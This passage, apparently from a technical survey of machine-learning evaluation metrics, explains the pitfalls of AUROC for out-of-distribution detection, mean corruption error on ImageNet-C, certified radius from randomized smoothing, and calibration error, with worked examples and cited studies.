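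Researchers still use the easier procedure in published work. For example, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, fitted part of a detector with 5,000 house-number images and included 21,032 others from the same source in the test. The detectors may also fail on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, found that existing detectors largely do not transfer to that field.

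### Known classes in the unknown set

AUROC is also reliable only if the images labelled "unknown" really are unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet-1K and found that many contained objects from the 1,000 known classes.

| Test set | Images containing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
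| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes a whole category overlapped with a known class. Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. In other cases, the images happened to contain a known object. Photographs in the "striped" category of Textures often show zebras, which are a known class.

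This contamination can penalise better classifiers. One test photograph showed a flying fox, an unknown class, in front of oranges, a known class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which the evaluation counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects, the false positive rate fell by more than half in some cases. On the Species dataset, such images made up more than 85 per cent of one strong detector's apparent mistakes.

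Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly unknown image in SSB-hard below all the familiar ones, and scores the 41.6 per cent with known objects like any other familiar image. Those images would rank below a familiar image about half the time, so the AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.927 on this set, for EVA02-L. If Bitterwolf and colleagues' estimate of 41.6 per cent is right, the detector must have given many images with known objects unusually low scores, which raised its AUROC.

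Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this contamination. They checked every image themselves and left out ambiguous ones. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO but averages the NINCO and SSB-hard results, so contamination in SSB-hard still affects the benchmark's main figure for near unknowns.

### When unknown inputs are rare

Even with clean test images, AUROC doesn't show what fraction of a detector's alarms will be correct. It compares one known image with one unknown image at a time, so it stays the same whether unknown images make up half of all inputs or one in a thousand.

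Suppose the sign reader processes 100,000 images, of which 100 show unknown objects. The detector catches 95 per cent of the unknown objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the known signs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so 1.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. The assumed detection rate is generous by current standards, since EVA02-L's best detector caught about 83 per cent of the unknown images in NINCO at a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

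Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised this weakness and also reported the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unknown images that the detector catches. The AUPR does depend on how common unknown images are, but only in the test set. In one of their tests, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and photographs of scenes as the unknowns, about two-thirds of the images were unknown. The AUPR for detecting them was 97 per cent, but this is a poor guide to how well the detector would work in a camera that rarely encounters unknown objects.

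A working system also needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that researchers have concentrated on scores and neglected such rules. The algorithm it examines bases its decisions on p-values calculated with a separate calibration set. AUROC involves no decisions, so it cannot show whether a rule works well.

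### When the mix of inputs changes

A change in the mix of images can reverse which of two scores has the higher AUROC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) studies this problem for scores that rank a classifier's correct answers above its mistakes. Its tests did not involve unknown classes, but AUROC is calculated the same way in both cases.

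The reversal happens because the combined AUROC also compares answers from different groups. Suppose a model that reads signs has a confidence of 0.9 for correct answers and 0.8 for mistakes on foggy images, and 0.6 for correct answers and 0.5 for mistakes on noisy images. The AUROC within each group is 1. If the groups are the same size and half the answers in each are wrong, the combined AUROC is only 0.75, because mistakes on foggy images have higher confidence than correct answers on noisy ones. Another score with an AUROC of 0.80 both within and between the groups would be worse on each group but better on the mixture.

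To see whether this happens in practice, Movahhedrad and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of artificial damage in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). They ran a ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs, each damaged in all 15 ways at three levels of severity, which made 45,000 images. At each level they compared four scores, including confidence and energy, in pairs, for a total of 18 comparisons. They used one part of the photographs to find which score appeared better in each comparison and another part to check the result.

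In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the same score won in all four families, and all 15 results held in the second part of the photographs for every possible mix of families. When the researchers treated the 15 types of damage as separate groups, the same score won on every type in 14 comparisons, but only ten of those wins held for every mix. Three remained unresolved, and one reversed by at least 0.05 AUROC under a particular mix. The reversal involved energy and the gap between the two largest logits, at the highest severity.

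Reversals were more common among 35 uncertainty scores for a language model, Stable LM 2 12B, on four sets of questions. In the data used for checking, one score beat the other on all four sets in 239 comparisons, and 66 of these reversed under some mix of the sets. Putting each score on a common scale across the sets removed all 66 reversals. Many reversals also depended on how the researchers marked the model's answers. Of 62 reversals they found in the first part of the data, only 13 persisted in the second part under all three marking methods.

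Such reversals can't happen in OOD detection when the known images stay the same and only the mix of unknown images changes. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind of unknown image, so a detector that has a higher AUROC than another on every kind also has a higher one on every mix. This is no longer guaranteed if the known images change too, for example when a camera tested mostly by day is later used mostly at night.

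## Corruption error and certified radius

OOD detection concerns unknown classes, whereas the mean corruption error (mCE) and the certified radius concern altered images of known classes. The mCE reflects average performance under common corruptions, and the certified radius reflects worst-case performance under small changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes the same distinction between average-case corruption robustness and worst-case adversarial robustness.

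### The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three types add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, from barely visible damage to a nearly unrecognisable picture, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

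The test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, so researchers may train on other kinds of altered images but should not train on these 15. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method, one per family, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3 per cent of images with impulse noise but only 56.5 per cent of those with altered brightness. The mCE therefore uses AlexNet as a reference. The corruption error (CE) for one type of damage is

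CE = (model's error rates added over the five severities) ÷ (AlexNet's error rates added over the same five)

The mCE is the average of the 15 CEs, written as a percentage. For Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6 per cent. A ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 for this noise, so its average error rate is about 0.80 × 88.6, or 70.9 per cent. Its other CEs range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network, such as the small SqueezeNet, scores above 100.

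### The plain average and the relative mCE

The ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an unweighted average error rate of about 61 per cent on corrupted images, calculated by multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's error rates. AlexNet's error rates also affect how much each corruption counts. One percentage point of error on brightness adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rate is lower on brightness.

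*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which tests a training method called the conditional entropy bottleneck, reports both the plain average and the mCE for ImageNet-C. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which use smaller images, researchers usually report only the plain average, and some papers call that the mCE too. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper divides by AlexNet's errors. The same ResNet-50 can have a plain average of 61 and an mCE of 76.7, so it could look better in a paper that reports the plain average.

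Another difficulty is that a network can lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on undamaged images. The relative mCE removes this effect by subtracting the error rate on clean images first:

relative CE = (model's average error − its clean error) ÷ (AlexNet's average error − its clean error)

The clean error is 23.9 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 43.5 per cent for AlexNet. For Gaussian noise, the relative CE is (70.9 − 23.9) ÷ (88.6 − 43.5), or 1.04, which Hendrycks and Dietterich write as 104. The noise raised the ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's, although the ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes. Its relative mCE over all 15 corruptions is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy.

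Other designs did improve on both measures. A DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6 per cent, higher than the ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 73.4 and its relative mCE 92.8. The relative mCE is a poor guide on its own because it favours networks with little accuracy to lose. A program that gave the same answer to every image would have a perfect score of zero.

### Whether gains carry over to new corruptions

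Many methods for lowering corruption error add altered images to the training set. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that such methods help most when the training alterations resemble the test corruptions. In one experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. Because overlaid copies look blurred, these networks classified motion-blurred images much more accurately, even without training on any, whereas training with colour changes brought no such gain.

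They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine common alterations, and used the features of a separate network to measure how similar each combination was to each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks trained with more similar combinations tended to have lower error on that corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is therefore not enough to make the test fair.

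To see how far the gains extend, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the new set would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The table gives plain average error rates for ResNet-50s, in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
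| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to the training images, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes a broader range of alterations, kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions. The new set does not settle the ranking either, because the results depended heavily on two of its ten corruptions. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian performed almost the same as standard training. Networks made robust by means other than altering the training images showed no consistent decline, and one vision transformer did better on the new set than on the old.

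There is also no dependable way to predict performance on corrupted data from clean data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, computed a wide range of proposed predictors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Predictors that worked for clean test images did not reliably work for corrupted ones.

### Scores on ImageNet-C since web-scale training

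Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which already include noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to such models, and that scores on the benchmark are levelling off near the top. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a Meta image model trained without labels, reports the best ImageNet-C result among the models it compares. If Li and colleagues are right, this result may partly reflect training on similarly corrupted images.

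Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated stickers. The classifier has to choose among only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. A large vision transformer trained on web images classified 99.8 per cent of undamaged photographs correctly, but only 45.2 per cent of mosaics and 24.6 per cent of photographs with stickers. After further training on the distortions, its accuracy rose to 80.6 per cent on mosaics and 67.4 per cent on stickers, so the damaged images still contained enough information to classify many of them.

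Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions, including mosaics, and did far better on the other three, including stickers. A few years earlier, people had outperformed models on damaged images by a wide margin. The models' mistakes overlapped only partly with people's. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images, the models scored between 0 and 0.4.

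### Accuracy under attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate changes to their input images. It tests the listed models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and fixes a limit on the size of each change. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks.

This score is stricter than corruption error, because a single successful alteration counts as a failure however many others the model would withstand. It is weaker than a guarantee, because a fifth attack may succeed on an image that survives four. Stronger attacks have often broken defences that had looked effective, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount many such cases in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A standard set of attacks at least prevents researchers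 from testing their own defences only against weak attacks. RobustBench also lists a lower figure for a model when someone finds a more damaging attack on it, and has separate rankings for common corruptions. Other researchers have rescored its public models on further kinds of test data.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues replace the search for attacks with a proof. Their method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier that puts noisy copies of an image to a vote. It works with any existing network, although the network needs training on noisy images to do well. For a photograph of a stop sign, the procedure is:

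1. Make 100 copies of the photograph and add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network classifies each copy, and the most common answer, here "stop", becomes the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "stop".
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that the network would label "stop". The chance that the true share is below p is at most 0.1 per cent.
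4. If p is above one half, output "stop" with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 are enough to establish that p is 0.9.

The guarantee holds because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among networks that give "stop" a share p of the votes, the worst case is one that divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In that case, a change of size d reduces the share for "stop" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of x. In the example, a change of 0.32 cuts the share from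 90 to 74 per cent, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to half. Any smaller change leaves "stop" with a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change 100 values by about 16 each on the usual 0–255 scale, or 1,000 values by about 5. Ordinary damage is far larger. Brightening every value in a standard 224-by-224 colour image by a tenth of the full range moves it a distance of about 39. A certified radius of 0.64, or even 3, therefore offers no assurance about fog or glare.

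Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50, and they certified a sample of 500. Classifying a photograph without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needs far fewer noisy copies.

### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

Each image has its own certified radius, so researchers summarise a test set by its certified accuracy at a radius r. This is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose the classifier labels three of four signs correctly, with radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its certified accuracy is 75 per cent at a radius of 0.2 and 50 per cent at 0.5. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best σ they found for each radius.

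| Radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy, since the network has to recognise objects through the noise. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound p is 0.99993 rather than 1, so the radius is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

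The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting each wrong answer or abstention as zero. For the four signs, it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.45. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarizes a classifier's certified accuracy at all radii in one number.

A classifier's average certified radius can rise while its accuracy on some classes falls sharply. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of noise. When the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.00, the average certified radius rose from 0.42 to 0.50, but accuracy on the weakest class fell from 55 to 21 per cent. In one example at σ = 1.00, the classifier recognised 68 per cent of ships and 22 per cent of cats. They explain that voting over noisy copies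 can shrink the region of images assigned to a class, especially when other classes surround it.

### The case against the average

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the average certified radius. Their first example is a program that labels every image "stop". Noise never changes its answer, so every vote is unanimous. On real stop signs the answer is also correct, so the certified radius depends only on how many noisy copies of the image the evaluator makes. With enough copies, the average over the whole test set can exceed any figure, even though the program recognises nothing.

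The number of copies can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Sun and colleagues compare this constant program with a classifier that gives the correct label to 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image. The test set has two equally common classes, and σ is 1.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant program | Average radius, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
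| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and the constant program stays ahead beyond 200 copies. This example depends on having only two classes. With ten equally common classes and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant program's average would be about 0.38 at σ = 1, well below the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues report for plain training on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The constant program is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for a good classifier on that test.

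Their other objection does apply to real classifiers. The radius grows steeply as p approaches 1. At σ = 1, raising an image's p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to its radius, roughly as much as raising another image's p from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below one half adds nothing to the average, so a small improvement that leaves p below one half doesn't count. The average therefore favours methods that raise p further on easy images and neglect hard ones.

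Sun and colleagues designed a training method to test this. Partway through training on noisy CIFAR-10 images, the method discarded the images that were still hard for the network. It then used the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that could still make the network misclassify them. In the table, "plain" means ordinary training on noisy images, and accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining.

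| σ | Best earlier average radius | New average radius | Training images kept (%) | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 91 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 80 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 58 | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The method beat all earlier results at every noise level, although its lead at σ = 0.25 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. At σ = 1.00, it discarded 42 per cent of the training images, and its accuracy was 9.5 points below that of plain training. On ImageNet, it came close to the best earlier averages but did not beat them.

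The higher averages reflect real gains at large radii. At a radius of 2.0 and σ = 1.00, certified accuracy was 20.6 per cent with the new method and 6.0 per cent with plain training. Sun and colleagues accept this progress but object that the average hides the accuracy lost at other radii. Among ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted their models and claimed a new best result, they found seven that relied on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

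They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, along with the distribution of p over the test images. An engineer can use that distribution to calculate the certified accuracy for any number of noisy copies without running the network again. The distribution may also show that neither of two classifiers is better throughout, which a single average cannot show.

### Why measured and certified accuracy differ

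At a given size limit, testing a classifier with attacks can overestimate its robustness, while certificates can underestimate it. Suppose a smoothed sign reader labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. Attacks with a size limit of 0.5 succeed on 15 of these 80, and another 50 have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its accuracy under attack is therefore 65 per cent, and its certified accuracy is 50 per cent. The remaining 15 correctly labelled photographs have neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 50 and 65 per cent, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

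Certified radii understate robustness partly because the formula uses only the vote share, so it has to allow for the most damaging boundary, a flat one. Real networks have curved boundaries, and an attacker may need a larger change to cross them. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out that networks trained on noise tend to change their outputs gradually around an image. They derive a new radius that accounts for this smoothness.

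The usual calculation also treats all votes against "stop" as votes for a single rival. If "stop" has 45 per cent of the votes and the runner-up only 20, the standard procedure abstains because "stop" has no majority. A formula that uses both shares gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. But the evaluator then needs bounds that hold for many classes at once, and dividing the permitted 0.1 per cent risk of error among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each bound looser. Delattre and colleagues group unlikely classes together so that the risk is divided among fewer bounds. This narrows the gap, though they found that loose bounds do not fully explain it.

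Published figures often differ simply because they describe different classifiers and different limits on how much an image may be changed. A typical RobustBench entry is an ordinary network trained on attacked images, and the most common limit applies to each pixel value separately. Cohen and colleagues' figures are for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, with a limit on the total Euclidean distance. Subtracting one published percentage from the other therefore does not measure how much robustness remains unproved.

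## Why the scores are reported separately

If a program halved all of a classifier's confidences, its calibration would get much worse, but the other three measures would stay the same. The road-sign reader from the earlier example had an ECE of 0.08, with accuracies of 85 and 70 per cent at confidences of 0.95 and 0.65. Halving lowers the confidences to 0.475 and 0.325, each 0.375 below the accuracy, so the ECE rises to 0.375. The images stay in the same order of confidence, so an AUROC based on confidence doesn't change. The mCE and the certified radius depend only on the classifier's answers, which halving doesn't change either.

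A model can likewise have a perfect ECE and rank images no better than chance. The version of the reader that gives every image a confidence of 0.79 has an ECE of zero, but every pair of images is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 both for ranking right answers above wrong ones and for ranking known objects above unknown ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes such constant predictions as perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

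ECE also makes little sense for unknown classes. Any label the model gives a pizzeria logo is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence is zero. Softmax cannot produce that, because the highest of forty class probabilities is always at least 0.025. Ovadia and colleagues therefore plotted the distribution of confidences for such images instead of calculating a calibration error.

Temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a network, can change the AUROC a little. It divides the logits by a constant, which can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with logits of 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73 in its top class, and one with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first image now ranks higher. In the ImageNet-1K results of Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of confidence from 76.0 to 77.1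 per cent on near unknowns and from 85.2 to 87.6 per cent on far ones.

### Calibrated but less useful

In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be useful. They simulated 400 data sets of 15,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes and compared three classifiers. One used the true probabilities. Another ranked the cases correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. The third was calibrated by construction but ranked the cases poorly. With the best possible cut-off between "yes" and "no", the miscalibrated classifier was about as useful as the true probabilities, and the calibrated one was consistently less useful.

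They also proved that correct ranking is enough whenever the decision is "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. For example, halving all the probabilities and the cut-off leaves every decision the same. The proof covers only two-way decisions of this form and assumes that the right cut-off is known.

Calibration makes the cut-off easier to find. Suppose that missing a stop sign is four times as bad as slowing down for nothing. A car with calibrated probabilities should slow down whenever "stop" has a probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.20. If the probabilities are all half what they should be, the right cut-off is 0.10, but engineers can find this out only by testing on labelled images. A ranking measure is therefore more useful when they can tune the cut-off, and calibration matters more when they have to use the probabilities as they are.

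### Foggy signs and clear logos

The standard detection test doesn't show the conflict between shift robustness and OOD detection because it includes no shifted images of known classes. Detectors therefore don't have to accept a foggy stop sign while rejecting a clear pizzeria logo.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test on ImageNet-1K, in which changed images of known classes count as familiar. They added 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. They kept the unknown images the same. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image using the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

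| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near unknowns. Confidence fell from the best of these three scores to the worst. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, dropping from 72.85 to 66.17. Training on images altered by AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum result on near unknowns to 69.66, the highest in the test.

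These averages understate the problem because the known images include about 45,000 ordinary photographs alongside 50,000 changed ones. For the AUROC of confidence to fall from 76.02 to 60.79 overall, it must be about 47 per cent on the changed images alone. This means that confidence ranked changed pictures of known objects slightly below pictures of unknown ones.

However, the network's low confidence on the changed images was often justified. Its accuracy fell from 76.2 per cent on the standard test to 54.4 per cent on the full-spectrum one, which implies that it classified only about 35 per cent of the changed images correctly. A well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence on images it usually gets wrong. When the detector uses this confidence as its score, better calibration on changed images can therefore lower the full-spectrum AUROC.

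Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag changed images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as images that a detector should flag, whereas the full-spectrum test counts those flags as errors. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps the full-spectrum convention. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to using a classifier's predictions to flag changed images, because in many applications a model should handle a noisy picture or a scan from another hospital, not just flag it.

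### Calibration on altered images

A low ECE on ordinary images may not hold when the images change. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images damaged in 16 ways, each at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell and ECE rose as the damage increased. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on lightly damaged images but rose sharply on heavily damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best under heavy damage, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help.

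The best method also depended on the test. The CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling spread its probabilities most evenly on images of house numbers, as it should for unknown classes. But it was worse calibrated than the averaged networks on heavily damaged images of known classes.

In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) on three kinds of medical images, which were photographs of skin, photographs of the back of the eye, and chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features. Two encoders have no results for the eye photographs, so there were 43 combinations of encoder and dataset. AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks images with a given diagnosis above images without it. The benchmark has no test with unknown classes.

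Lin and colleagues then blurred, compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded the images. Across the 43 combinations, the losses of AUROC and calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so each accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the other. On skin images, for instance, the encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still ranked diagnoses well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038.

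In six tests of recalibration, standard methods cut ECE by 54 to 77 per cent, while AUROC changed by about 0.001 on average. One encoder's ECE on eye photographs fell from 0.150 to 0.034. A high ECE is therefore often easy to fix, whereas improving a poor ranking requires better features or more training. But Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that a correction fitted to ordinary images may not hold on degraded ones.

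### A score relative to other models

Lin and colleagues combine four measures into a Clinical Reliability Score: AUROC, calibration, robustness (how much AUROC survives degraded images) and label efficiency (how much survives with fewer labelled training images). They put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with end points taken from the 15 encoders, and calculate

score = 0.60 × dominance + 0.25 × closeness to the ideal + 0.15 × weakest measure

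One encoder dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Its dominance is the share of the other encoders that it dominates. Closeness to the ideal is 1 minus the average squared shortfall from a perfect 1. Suppose an encoder has scaled results of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and dominates half of the others. Its closeness is 1 − (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 4, or 0.875, and its score is 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.06, or 0.58.

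The end points and the 15 reference encoders stay fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change earlier scores. In trials that recalculated everything whenever models were added, existing scores changed by 0.053 on average and by up to 0.167. However, a score has meaning only relative to this group. An encoder that was the best of the group on three measures and the worst on the fourth would dominate none of the others and score only 0.19.

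Ranking by this score instead of by AUROC reversed 21 of the 105 pairwise comparisons. PanDerm, an encoder specialised for skin images, rose from fourth place to first with 0.703, just ahead of MedSigLIP with 0.701. When the researchers resampled their repeated runs, PanDerm came first 66 per cent of the time and MedSigLIP 34 per cent, so it is unclear which is better. The same three encoders remained the top three under 1,000 random changes to the score's weights. But when Lin and colleagues used two of the datasets to predict the highest-scoring encoder on the third, the prediction was wrong all three times.

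### Whether calibration and detection go together

Two studies from 2026 give opposite impressions of how ECE relates to OOD detection. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compared a new method with existing ones, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones. The table shows five of the ten methods in its main comparison, with scores averaged over three runs.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
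|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 0.010 | 0.802 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.019 | 0.842 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.045 | 0.856 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 0.092 | 0.861 |

VOLTA had the best ECE but only the fifth-best AUROC, while the hyperbolic classifier had the best AUROC but the second-worst ECE. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions with random parts of the network switched off, did well on both, so Ray and Srivastava's results don't support the fundamental trade-off they see between the two. Across the ten methods, the correlation between ECE and AUROC is about 0.35, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

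By contrast, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found that models with a higher ECE tended to be worse at detection (a correlation of about −0.8). They studied seven methods for training on data with many wrong labels, mainly on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 to 90 per cent of the labels corrupted.

Mao and colleagues trace the poor detection to known images that the model misclassifies with low confidence, which made up 93 per cent of all errors. The energy score separated these images from unknown ones no better than chance, and sometimes worse. For one training method, the AUROC for this separation fell from about 71 to 50 per cent when the labels were corrupted, even though the model made fewer errors. They call this "uncertainty collapse", and high accuracy did not prevent it. With half the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, two methods had accuracies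 of 77.0 and 74.6 per cent, but their AUROCs on unknown images close to the known ones were 77.4 and 47.8 per cent.

The studies differ in what they varied. Mao and colleagues varied the training and applied the same energy score to every model. Energy and confidence both come from the logits, so wrong labels can damage both calibration and detection. Ray and Srivastava trained on correct labels, and their methods used different detection scores, such as a distance between features or the gap between the top two logits. VOLTA has one temperature for its stated confidence and another for its detection score, so engineers could change either measure without affecting the other.

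So neither correlation holds in general, and most of Mao and colleagues' results come from single runs. Results from larger collections of models, described later, are also mixed. One study reports correlations across 326 image models, but the correlation was close to zero among the entries to a road-scene challenge.

### One estimate for several purposes

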